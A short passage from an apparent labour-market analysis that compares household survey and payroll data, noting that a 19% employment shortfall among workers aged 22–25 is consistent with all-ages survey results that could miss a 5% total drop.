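| US household survey, ages 22–25, to June 2025 | 9% |

These limits apply to differences between groups, so a loss that hit both groups equally could exceed them. They also come from different periods, and only the all-ages household comparison extends to 2026.

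The results for all ages do not contradict the payroll records of young workers. The household survey could have missed a 5% drop in total employment, and a 19% shortfall in such a small age group lowers the total by far less than that.
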